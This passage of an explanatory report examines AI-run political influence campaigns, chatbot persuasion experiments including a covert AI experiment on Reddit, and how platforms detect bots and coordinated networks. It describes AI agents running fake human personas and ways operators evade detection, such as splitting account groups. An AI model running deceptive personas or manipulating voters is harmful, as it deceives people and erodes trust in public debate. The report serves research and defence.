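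If the two are the same campaign, as seems likely, its audience came from a few dozen accounts averaging at least 2,500 followers each. It would then be a poor example of a vast bot army, at least on Meta's platforms. Meta says that AI generated some of the content, but does not mention agents. It may have lacked evidence of how the accounts were run, since a platform can see an account's behaviour more easily than the software that controls it. The US intelligence agencies and outside researchers who investigated the campaigns may have had other evidence.

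Less is known about the Chinese campaign. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reported that US officials said China had tested the same methods. One of the Israeli companies also says its work was only a test, so perhaps two of the four campaigns were closer to trials than to finished operations.

That company is IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware. Co-founder Maor Sellek said that IntelEye bought 10,000 social media accounts and gave AI agents control of them, but that only about 1,000 worked. This helps explain why some reports mention thousands of accounts and others about a thousand.

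IntelEye's agents ran on a DeepSeek model and joined discussions about the coming Israeli election. They published posts for and against the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and commented on other posts to increase engagement. Sellek said the agents were not very successful.

Sellek told the newspaper that "IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns." He described the project as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and how to detect that misuse. The posts on both sides of the argument fit that explanation, since a company campaigning for Netanyahu would have little reason to attack him. But a company developing a product to sell to either side might also post on both sides, and so might one that wanted its personas to look independent. Even if the project was research, it involved real users on public platforms before an election, and they had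 presumably not agreed to take part. IntelEye's poor results are easier to believe than its account of its motives, although a company that denies running influence campaigns has some reason to play down its success.

Researchers who studied the four campaigns considered them fairly crude. People still chose the targets and political aims, and IntelEye also bought its accounts. On Schroeder and colleagues' four-level scale, agents that open accounts and coordinate their own posts are past the second level, where people direct most of what the personas do. To reach the third level, they would also have to adapt their tactics to users' reactions, and the ability to open accounts and coordinate posts does not show that they can.

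Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, expects agent-led campaigns to become more common as the technology spreads. He told *The New York Times* that, as well as adding scale, agents can "blend in and look more like a human user". The campaigns reported so far are evidence that agents can take over the routine work, but weaker evidence that they do it especially well.

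### How common are agent-run campaigns?

A month before *The New York Times* published its report, Meta said it had not yet seen hostile groups use agents "extensively at scale". The two statements are compatible because thirty-five accounts are few for Meta. Meta's report also described about 575,000 mass-produced accounts from Pakistan, and IntelEye's working accounts would amount to less than 0.2% of that number. In October, after the newspaper's investigation, Schroeder and colleagues still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. A few early, partly supervised campaigns would not contradict that finding.

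Meta thinks there has been an important shift from using AI to generate content to building AI into automated systems that can produce and distribute content with little human work on each item. It also believes that its defences still work, because investigators caught the networks through their behaviour, their technical traces and the connections between their accounts, which better writing does not hide. Meta has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the cases from other investigators mostly support it. For example, Anthropic noticed LKM Company's network when its sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes.

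The known networks have also stayed about the same size while becoming more automated. fox8 had 1,140 accounts in 2023, and the Russian network on X had 968 in 2024. In 2026 the Israeli commenting network had 1,259, while the Malaysian platform and IntelEye each had about 1,000. The sample is small and uneven, but the steady size is what one would expect if AI had made text almost free to produce but left working accounts relatively scarce.

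Russian and Chinese inauthentic accounts on X halved their posting between 2024 and 2026, according to *More Sophistication, Less Slop* by Two Six Technologies, a US national security contractor. The company counted between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts for each country throughout the period. It found no significant change in the length of their original posts and no wide use of AI agents to create accounts. It concludes that operators are probably using AI to improve their posts rather than to produce more of them.

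This is evidence against the assumption that cheaper text must lead to a flood of propaganda. An operator whose old posts went unread has little to gain from publishing twice as many. However, Two Six Technologies can count only the accounts that it recognises. If half of 10,000 equally active accounts became so convincing that nobody identified them, the measured volume would fall by half even if every account kept posting as much as before. Two Six's findings are therefore strong evidence against a surge in posts from recognisable accounts, but only weak evidence against a surge from accounts that nobody has identified.

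However, the 200,000 Chinese accounts that X removed in August were about 18 times the highest number that Two Six counted as active for China. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because many of the removed accounts may have been idle or unrelated to politics. Schroeder and colleagues also cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, and researchers detected no loss of credibility in a survey experiment. Some operators have evidently used AI to increase their output, even if Russian and Chinese accounts on X as a whole have not.

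### The 2026 US midterms

Investigations of the November midterms found AI-generated personas and a familiar Russian campaign, but did not show that bots dominated the debate. Before the vote, a *New York Times* investigation identified hundreds of AI-generated "influencers" on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube that looked like ordinary supporters and promoted political messages. Researchers at Purdue University had also identified such accounts, and Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, found several more on YouTube.

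A campaign worker could upload each video by hand, so an AI-generated face doesn't show that an account is a bot. These accounts could still contribute to synthetic consensus, because viewers would be wrong about who was talking to them. But counting them as an agent-run network would require evidence about who or what was operating them.

Alethea also found that Doppelganger, the long-running Russian campaign, was trying to interfere in elections in the United States, Israel and France. The network used more than 1,000 fake accounts, posed as leading Israeli and French media, and spread about 150,000 posts in three days, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Alethea* (2026). Divided equally, that is up to 50 posts per account per day, which is more like the noisy bots in the first town forum than the quiet ones in the second. These totals cover the whole network and don't measure how many Americans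 saw any of the posts.

The campaign had also changed its targets. In May, Meta noticed that Doppelganger's adverts on its platforms no longer targeted Israel, but by October Alethea was reporting interference in Israel. Pressure on one platform may have pushed the operators to another, or they may have become more interested in Israel as its election approached.

Israel also had home-grown networks. Ettinger (2026) reported in *Ben-Gvir's secret online army?* that the watchdog FakeReporter had found more than 100 AI-generated profiles posing as Israelis. They amplified the far-right party Otzma Yehudit and attacked its rivals and allies. Counting IntelEye's accounts and Doppelganger, at least three separate networks were active around one election. The American findings are less concentrated, and the United States has a much larger online population, so a thousand accounts would be harder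 to notice there and probably less influential.

None of these discoveries shows that bots changed a result. DiResta (2026) observes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can improve both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains uncertain. Measuring that effect requires studying people rather than counting accounts.

### Operations that nobody caught

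Carelessness often exposed the operations named here. The fox8 bots posted ChatGPT's refusal messages. The Iranian propagandists used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to get access to Claude, but then told Claude where they worked. More disciplined operators are less likely to appear in threat reports, so the known cases probably make influence operations look clumsier than they are.

Investigators' findings also depend on where they look. Anthropic sees people using Claude, often while they are still planning a campaign. It closed several operations before they could build an audience, so we can't tell from their low ratings how they would have done if left alone. A social media company usually sees the accounts but not the planning. If the operator runs an open-weight model on private computers, no AI company can see the planning either. GoLaxy's system became public through a leak, and investigators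 can't rely on leaks to detect operations.

These reports are also biased in the other direction, and someone who read only them could easily overestimate how sophisticated the average operation is. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Monitoring firms have a commercial reason to publicise alarming networks, and newspapers would rather cover those than another failed crypto bot.

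Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake, and their solution gives a rough idea of how many networks might be missing. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose that two companies search independently for bot networks. One finds 20, the other finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The estimated total is:

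20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60

The companies have found 30 different networks between them, so another 30 remain undiscovered. But the method assumes that one company's discoveries don't affect the other's, and investigators exchange tips. Meta found the Burke Institute's accounts with OpenAI's help, and Anthropic began its Kenyan investigation after a tip from OpenAI. If tips raised the overlap from five to ten, the estimate would fall to 30 networks, of which the companies would have found 25, so they would think they had missed only five. The estimate would also be too low if some networks were hard for everyone to find.

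A very large hidden network is less plausible than many small ones. If each account has a one in 1,000 chance of making a mistake that exposes the whole network, such as posting an AI model's refusal message, a network of 100 accounts has about a 10% chance of exposure. That chance rises to 63% for 1,000 accounts and 99% for 5,000. Operators could reduce this risk by splitting their accounts into groups that share no servers, email domains or wording. Investigators might then catch one group and mistake it for the whole operation.

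## Can bots change what people believe?

Bots could change people's beliefs by arguing with them, or by changing what they think other people believe. In the town deciding whether to close its high street to cars, a bot might win over one shopkeeper by explaining how deliveries would work. Another shopkeeper might read a dozen comments from apparent neighbours who support the plan, decide that the argument is lost and stop objecting, even though none of the comments gave a good reason for the plan.

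Researchers know much more about argument. Chatbots are now better than expert humans at changing people's minds this way, at least when people have a conversation with them. But most of the effect on beliefs fades within months, and few people seek out such conversations.

### Conversations with a persuasive chatbot

The largest set of experiments is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. The researchers paid 76,977 adults in the UK to discuss politics with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model that argued for it. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect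 remained.

Views about candidates seem harder to change, at least in the United States. In a *Nature* paper, Hause Lin and colleagues tested this with 2,306 Americans about two months before the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. One supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect in the US experiment lasted a month, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

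A few points on a scale rarely change a vote. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 will still vote for Trump. The political scientist Lisa Argyle says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that the bot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate, but not how they see their own. But roughly one in ten participants in Canada and Poland switched their voting intention, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* puts the American figure at one in 25.

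*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with human persuaders. In 600 short debates, 900 participants each argued an assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents also received basic details about the participant, such as age, gender and politics. With those details, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Without them, it had no clear advantage. The researchers measured opinions only once after the debate, so they could not tell how long the effect lasted. The debate format may also have hardened people's views, because in every condition except GPT-4 with personal details, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to defend.

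Most of those human opponents were presumably not especially good at debating. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win a £1,000 prize. Most returned for a second round after training against the AI that had beaten them. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

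| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The AI also raised more money than professional canvassers did. People who talked to Claude about Save the Children gave the charity 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the control group did. Those who talked to the canvassers, recruited from a firm that used to raise money for the charity, gave about 7 pence more than the control group.

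Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the researchers offered the charity participants a new bonus, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants gave away.

### Would a disguised bot argue as well?

The AI's lead over the debaters seems to have come mainly from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it tied with the coached debaters. Whether the claims were true made little difference to how persuasive they were, and participants were poor at noticing false ones.

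A bot posing as a person would look suspicious if it answered every message instantly with 300 words of statistics. Participants found the AI more human when its replies were slower and shorter, so a disguised bot would probably have to give up most of the AI's persuasive advantage. It would still argue about as well as a coached debating champion, and an operator could run thousands of such bots.

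Claiming to be human doesn't seem to make a bot's argument more persuasive. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower university fees available to state residents. It told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was a person. Both versions were equally persuasive, immediately and five weeks later. A false identity still helps a bot network by getting the bot into the conversation and making its argument look like another neighbour's opinion.

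The swarm scenario also assumes that agents would gain a lot by tailoring messages to each reader's beliefs. The evidence for this is weak. In the UK experiments of 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added an average of 0.43 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The debate study originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive when it had personal details. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) corrected a calculation error, and the difference is no longer statistically significant. The study was fairly small, so personalisation may still help somewhat.

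An operator might gain more from training a model to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind, and used it to choose the best of at least 12. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model. But the second model learned from 56,283 conversations in which the researchers knew how far each person's opinion had moved, and few operators have data like that. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the 2026 study, doesn't allow its researchers to share most transcripts, partly because somebody could use them for this kind of training.

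### From a paid conversation to a feed

Someone scrolling through a feed is much harder to persuade than a paid participant in an experiment. The participant has agreed to take part, has to read the messages to answer them, and hears only one side. In the US election experiment, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). A person scrolling on a phone can skip a post in a second, and the next post may argue the opposite.

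An AI's message can change people's minds even if they don't reply to it. In the 2025 UK experiments, reading a 200-word AI-written message moved opinions by about 7 points, roughly 70% as much as a conversation. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, also found that AI-written messages changed attitudes, even on an assault weapons ban. These messages were more like posts in a feed than conversations are, but the participants still had a reason to read them.

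Chen and colleagues tested how many people would talk to a political chatbot outside a survey by advertising one on Meta's platforms and offering people $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. The researchers estimate that if 130 million Americans saw the advert and responded at the same rate, the chatbot would gain about 57,000 votes.

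The researchers put the chatbot's cost at between $48 and $74 per vote, compared with $100 for ordinary video adverts, which were about as persuasive in their surveys. The comparison depends heavily on how much of each effect they assumed would survive outside a survey. They had asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect would survive if it ran as a YouTube advert that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. Because experts tend to overestimate persuasion, the researchers used 1% for the adverts, but they assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. At 14%, the adverts would have cost about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot.

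Newer models may do better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared several of them with real campaign adverts and concluded that AI could be a powerful alternative. However good their arguments, bots would still have to get people to listen. Unlike an advertiser, a bot network can try to do this by joining discussions that people are already having.

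### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried this on r/changemyview, a Reddit community with almost four million members. Users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used AI to reply to 1,061 posts without telling anyone. For each post, AI models wrote 16 possible replies and another model chose the best. A researcher checked it for harmful content, and a semi-automated account posted it, typically after about 15 minutes.

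The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports three versions of the experiment. When the AI saw only the post, 17% of its replies earned a delta. When it also received a guess at the user's age, gender, politics and other details, 18% did, so personalisation again added very little. The third version used a model trained on past replies that had earned deltas, to write like a successful member of the community, and 9% of its replies earned one. People's replies earned a delta 3% of the time. According to the draft, no user had raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

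Reddit users were furious when they found out about the experiment. Some accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers apologised for breaking the community's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so and that disclosure would have ruined the study. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

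The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but described the risks to users as minimal. The university's ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but its decisions were not legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. Reddit banned the accounts. The researchers decided not to publish their results, and the university promised to review how it assesses such projects, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

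The experiment is valuable evidence because it took place on a real platform, with unpaid users who didn't know they were in a study. But those users had asked strangers to change their minds, so they were unusually receptive. Users can also award a delta for a good point that barely changes their opinion, and nobody checked what they believed a month later.

The numbers have weaknesses too. The team left out 583 posts, more than half of the total, because they were later deleted. If the three versions had equal shares of the remaining 478, the AI earned about 70 deltas. Even if it earned none on the deleted posts, its success rate across all posts would be about 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate. The human rate is a low standard because it includes everyone who replied directly to a post, however carelessly. But the two better versions of the AI also outperformed about 96% to 98%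 of the community's most experienced members.

The false identities make it hard to tell why the replies worked. A reader may concede a point about sexual violence to someone who claims to have survived it, even if the argument is weak. Real bot networks would lie in the same way, so the deception made the experiment more realistic but less informative about how persuasive the arguments were. The experiment also placed only one AI reply under each post, so it couldn't test what happens when a group of bots agrees.

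### Fake majorities

Synthetic consensus works only if it first raises readers' estimates of how many people hold an opinion. Suppose a resident has asked 20 neighbours whether to close the high street to cars, and eight said yes, so the resident puts support at 40%. Then ten strangers comment in favour online. If the resident treats them like the neighbours, the estimate rises to 18 out of 30, or 60%. If the comments sound so similar that the resident suspects a single author and counts them as one person, it rises only to 9 out of 21, or 43%. Bots therefore gain much more from seeming independent than from writing well.

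The new estimate must then change what the resident thinks or does. Some people will assume that the majority knows something they don't. Others will keep their opinion but stop expressing it, which makes the false majority look even larger to the next reader. Many will ignore the apparent majority. The persuasion experiments don't show how common each reaction is, because they measured people's own opinions, not their estimates of other people's.

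Experiments on "committed minorities" come closer. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli used groups of LLMs in place of people in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024). In most of these experiments, 24 agents met repeatedly in pairs. Each agent chose a name from a list, and the pair succeeded if both chose the same one. Once the whole group used one name, the researchers introduced agents that always chose the same alternative. They counted the group as converted when 95% of the last 72 meetings succeeded under the new conditions. A large enough minority of these agents could overturn the convention.

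In a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, people played a similar game, and a committed minority of about a quarter of the group was enough to change the name that everybody used.

These games reward players for matching each other, so players benefit from switching to a name that is gaining ground. A resident who changes their mind about the high street gets no such reward, except perhaps the comfort of fitting in. The results probably apply best where people want to do what others do, as with slang, hashtags or the choice of a platform. They support the *Science* article's idea that a swarm could change a community's vocabulary better than the idea that a swarm could change a community's convictions.

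Making up a quarter of a large platform would take an enormous number of bots, but six would make up a quarter of a discussion with 24 participants. If people judge opinion from the few threads they read, an operator could create a false majority in the threads that matter without coming close to one across the platform. The LLM experiments also suggest that hostile agents could change the habits of other AI agents, and the results apply more directly to those agents than to people.

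### Effects of real campaigns

The best-known study of a real campaign, Eady and colleagues (2023), found no detectable effect from the Russian Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts in 2016. The average user in the most exposed 1% saw about 230 times as much of the material as the average user in the other 99%. With exposure this concentrated, the campaign would have needed to affect a few people very strongly to change the average across all users.

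The campaign may have had an effect too small to detect. A survey of 1,500 people typically has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so it could easily miss a shift of half a point, which can decide a close election. The campaign also used human staff, who couldn't hold thousands of long conversations at once. The finding is good evidence that a famous operation can have little measurable effect, but weaker evidence about what an AI-run one could do.

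AI seems to have helped one state-backed propaganda site avoid the usual trade-off between quantity and credibility. Wack and colleagues (2025) detected no loss of credibility when the site's output grew. But if its articles seem only as credible as before, they won't persuade more people unless more people read them.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that this pattern will continue, with most people still reading little political news and public opinion remaining hard to change on a large scale for long. AI would then matter more by helping weaker groups produce propaganda and monitor people, and by letting governments build their preferred story into the models. The fading effects in the 2026 experiments fit this view, but they came from one conversation or a few. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that repeated conversations might sustain the effect or add to it.

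### How many votes could bots change?

Suppose a bot network tries to influence an election with 10 million voters. It reaches 2% of them, 10% of those have a conversation with a bot, and 3 in 100 of those change their vote:

10,000,000 × 2% × 10% × 3% = 600

If a third of the effect lasts until election day, the network has changed 200 votes. These percentages are illustrative, but 3 in 100 is close to the one in 25 who switched in the American experiment, and a third of that experiment's effect lasted a month. The table shows what happens when the other numbers change.

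| Assumptions | Votes changed at first | Votes changed if a third of the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 600 | 200 |
| 0.9% have a conversation, as with the Meta advert | 54 | 18 |
| 10 in 100 change their vote, as in Canada and Poland | 2,000 | about 670 |
| The network reaches 20% of voters | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| The network reaches 20%, and 10 in 100 change their vote | 20,000 | about 6,700 |
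| The network reaches 50%, half have a conversation, and 10 in 100 change their vote | 250,000 | about 83,000 |

If one candidate leads by 50,000 votes, or 0.5% of the total, about 25,000 switches would erase the lead, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. That is 125 times the 200 lasting switches in the original example. Even if the network reached every voter, it would produce only 10,000 lasting switches, so at least two of the numbers in the example would have to rise a lot. An operator who acted just before the vote would lose fewer switches to fading, but would still have to reach about 83% of voters.

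Bots could have more influence in a small community, where it is easier to reach a large share of voters. If a town has 10,000 voters and half of them use the same local forum, keeping the other original percentages gives 15 changed votes, enough to overturn a lead of up to 29 votes in a council election.

The sum also leaves out the 180,000 people in the original example who read a bot's posts but never reply. If reading is about 70% as persuasive as a conversation, roughly 2 in 100 of them would switch under survey conditions. If 14% of that effect survived in a real feed, as the median expert predicted for adverts, the posts would change about 500 more votes. This estimate is probably too high, because people can scroll past a post but not past the kind of advert the experts considered. Even so, brief contact with many people might matter almost as much as long conversations with a few.

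An AI assistant that people already consult could influence them without first having to find an audience. If 40% of 10 million voters discussed the election with one and 3% of those voters switched, 120,000 votes would change. Ordinary bot operators don't control such assistants, though they may try to influence them through the text they publish. The companies that run the assistants have far more direct control over what they argue.

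Rival campaigns can run persuasive bots too, which could cancel out some of these votes. Other effects wouldn't cancel out. If two networks harass journalists on opposite sides, they may silence both groups, and a count of changed votes would not include that harm. A bot that poses as someone's friend for a year may also have more influence than a stranger in a 14-minute chat, but none of these experiments tested that.

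The count also doesn't measure trust. After the Reddit experiment, Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members of r/changemyview would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could do its job if they didn't. The AI's replies had earned perhaps 70 deltas, but the moderators' announcement drew some 1,500 comments, and everyone who read it learned that a sympathetic commenter on the site might be a bot.

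## Can platforms and communities keep bots out?

A platform can look for bots among its existing accounts or make it harder for operators to get new ones. AI has done the most to weaken detection methods that rely on reading what accounts write. It has done less to hide accounts' technical traces, or to help one operator pass as thousands of different people when a site demands proof. But stronger proof requires ordinary users to pay or give up privacy, or shuts some of them out.

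### Judging one account at a time

*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) describes three levels at which detection can work: the account, its content and the wider campaign. On the town forum, a moderator might notice that an account is two days old, that its complaint about the bypass sounds like a chatbot wrote it, or that thirty accounts have begun making the same complaint.

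People are poor at recognising AI from its writing. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people pairs of conversations about the same Reddit post, one real and one written by an LLM. Participants picked the real one 61% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They were right 66% of the time against GPT-4o and 56% against Llama 3, an open-weight model. Those who did best mostly noticed the tone, and found the AI conversations too polite, formal or agreeable.

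This probably overstates how well people would do today. Both models date from 2024, and the researchers told them to behave like Reddit users but gave them no personas. Unlike people scrolling through a feed, the participants also knew that one conversation in each pair was fake. News articles seem no easier to judge. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements and could not reliably distinguish articles by six LLMs from human ones, even when the model was small and open-weight.

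Software does better. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models write one-sentence replies in the style of real users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. A classifier distinguished these from human replies at least 85% of the time. After the researchers tuned the models for realism, its accuracy was 70% to 80%. A reply's toxicity was one of the best clues on all three platforms. However, most of the models were small, and the classifier had trained on examples from the same models, which a platform couldn't do for an unfamiliar bot.

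LLMs can be worse than people at detecting other LLMs. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school pupils played a live group game in which some of the players were secretly AI. LLMs that read the games' dialogue identified the AI players more accurately than chance, but much less accurately than the human players did. Reading more of the dialogue often didn't help the LLMs.

A platform can detect bots more reliably by judging everything an account has written. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) runs two AI-text detectors over all of an account's tweets, summarises the scores and combines them with signs from the account's behaviour. If a detector were right about any single post 75% of the time and its mistakes were independent, the majority verdict on 21 posts would be right more than 99% of the time. In practice the mistakes are correlated, because a detector may misjudge every post by a person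 who writes stiffly or drafts everything with ChatGPT.

AI-written text is awkward to police because a real person may be posting it. In a policy announced in March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, declined to restrict it across the site. According to PPC Land (2026), he called AI-assisted writing part of how people will communicate, "albeit annoying", and said Reddit would focus on whether a human was behind the account.

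Published test scores can also overstate how well detectors work. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* attributes this to the common practice of comparing bots with randomly chosen users, many of whom post too rarely to be mistaken for bots. It recommends testing against people who post as often as bots do, and adds that detectors often fail once bots' personas change.

### Why a good detector can flag more people than bots

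Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 1% are bots. Its detector catches 95% of the bots and wrongly flags 1% of the people:

1,000,000 × 95% = 950,000 bots

99,000,000 × 1% = 990,000 people

The detector is right about 99% of accounts, but more than half of the accounts it flags belong to people. People outnumber bots 99 to 1, so the small share of people it wrongly flags is a larger group than the bots it catches. The table shows how the result changes with the share of bots and the error rate.

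| Bots' share of accounts | People wrongly flagged | Bots flagged | People flagged | Bots' share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9,500,000 | 900,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 950,000 | 990,000 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 95,000 | 999,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 950,000 | 99,000 | 91% |

As a platform removes more bots, a larger share of the accounts it flags will belong to people. These false positives also rule out relying on a single piece of text to identify bots. If a classifier like the one Pagan and colleagues built were right about 75% of both bots and people, then on a platform with 1 million bots among 100 million accounts, it would flag 750,000 bots and 24.75 million people. Only about one in 34 flagged accounts would be a bot.

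A platform that deleted every flagged account would therefore remove a lot of human users. It can instead raise the threshold for flagging, which lets more bots through, or give flagged accounts a second test. Reddit has chosen the second test for doubtful cases. It may ask accounts that merely look automated to show that a person is behind them, while it removes an average of 100,000 accounts a day that it considers clearly harmful.

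The second test can also shut out real people. If 5% of the 990,000 people in the example couldn't or wouldn't complete it, 49,500 of them would lose access. PPC Land reported that after Reddit's announcement, one user described losing an Instagram account that had been wrongly flagged as automated. She had sent in videos of herself but didn't get the account back, and she found no human to appeal to. Others worried that people could report opponents as bots to force them through the checks, since Reddit planned to count users' suspicions as evidence.

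### Looking for coordination

Coordination detectors look for similarities between accounts that would be improbable if the accounts were independent. They can find campaigns even when each account looks normal or has a person running it. For example, one resident complaining about ambulances is unremarkable, but thirty accounts that post closely matching complaints within minutes of one another, night after night, are unlikely to be independent.

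These detectors are hard to test because researchers rarely know which real accounts are coordinated. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) addressed this by adding invented campaigns to a copy of real data. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on the messaging app Telegram, covering the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran. They then added groups of 5 to 20 invented channels, for which an LLM generated ordinary posts as cover and a fictional story to promote. They posted nothing on Telegram itself.

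Three older kinds of detector checked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting. Each worked very well against campaigns that showed the pattern it checked for, but was of little use against the rest. A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better, finding every campaign that posted its story often, including those that mixed English and Russian. For campaigns that posted their story less often, however, at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

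Lowering the detector's threshold would catch more of the quiet channels, but it would also wrongly flag more real ones, and some political groups would be affected more than others. To find 80% of the channels in the hardest quiet campaign, the detector had to wrongly flag 16.6% of real channels. It flagged 30% of those devoted to alternative views of geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and other Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some groups were small, however. There were only eight Israeli channels, and a different detector wrongly flagged five of them during the June 2025 war. The errors fell mostly on channels that relay the same news agencies or echo one another, so a platform could suppress a political community because its members share sources.

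Coordination is also often honest, and *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) stresses that it doesn't always come from manipulation. For example, 200 residents who send the council a cycling club's template letter have coordinated, but each of them agrees with it. Schroeder and colleagues nevertheless prefer detecting coordination to judging whether posts are true, because then nobody has to decide what counts as misinformation. They want platforms to run coordination detectors continuously, with public audits. They expect attackers to adapt and don't think any detector will stop all manipulation, so they aim to make it more expensive and easier to discover.

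Schroeder and colleagues also recommend testing detectors against simulated swarms. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tried this on a simulated Telegram where AI agents also ran the ordinary channels, and every detector failed. The ordinary agents' posts were about 40 times more alike in meaning than those of real channels, so the campaigns no longer stood out. The campaign channels also posted more cover material in the simulation, which explains some of the failure. A detector's score in an AI-run simulation, good or bad, may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would work on a real platform. But real platforms could become more like the simulation if people let AI write more of their posts.

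### Devices, addresses and new accounts

Platforms can record an account's device type, network address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and sign-up details. Better writing doesn't change the phone or server an account uses, so a platform can still link 300 supposed strangers who all register from one device. This is why Meta can say its defences still work even though AI-generated content is now nearly standard in many of the threats it tracks, including influence operations. But these signals also produce false alarms, because a library, a university or a mobile operator can put thousands of people behind one address.

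AI helps the defenders too. Meta says image-understanding software has let its investigators find banned material from terrorist organisations about ten times faster. But the company concedes that removing a network usually moves the operators elsewhere and rarely stops them, so it wants the difficulty of starting again to grow faster than they can handle.

Limits on new accounts serve the same purpose. A platform can restrict how many accounts share a phone number, or make newcomers wait before they can use certain features. *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon* (McKay, 2026) reports that in 2026 Reddit limited "Old Reddit", the stripped-down version of its site, to people logged in to accounts more than six months old. After Reddit began letting users hide their posting history, moderators complained that bot farms were exploiting the change. One proposed that accounts should be at least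 a year old before they could hide their history, to "increase the $ cost of bot farming to reduce bot farms."

Waiting periods make a deleted account slow to replace, but they work less well against suppliers who keep a stock of old accounts, as the makers of the 575,000 accounts in Pakistan apparently did. Waiting periods also frustrate genuine newcomers. For example, someone who joins the town forum to object to a newly announced bypass can't wait six months to post.

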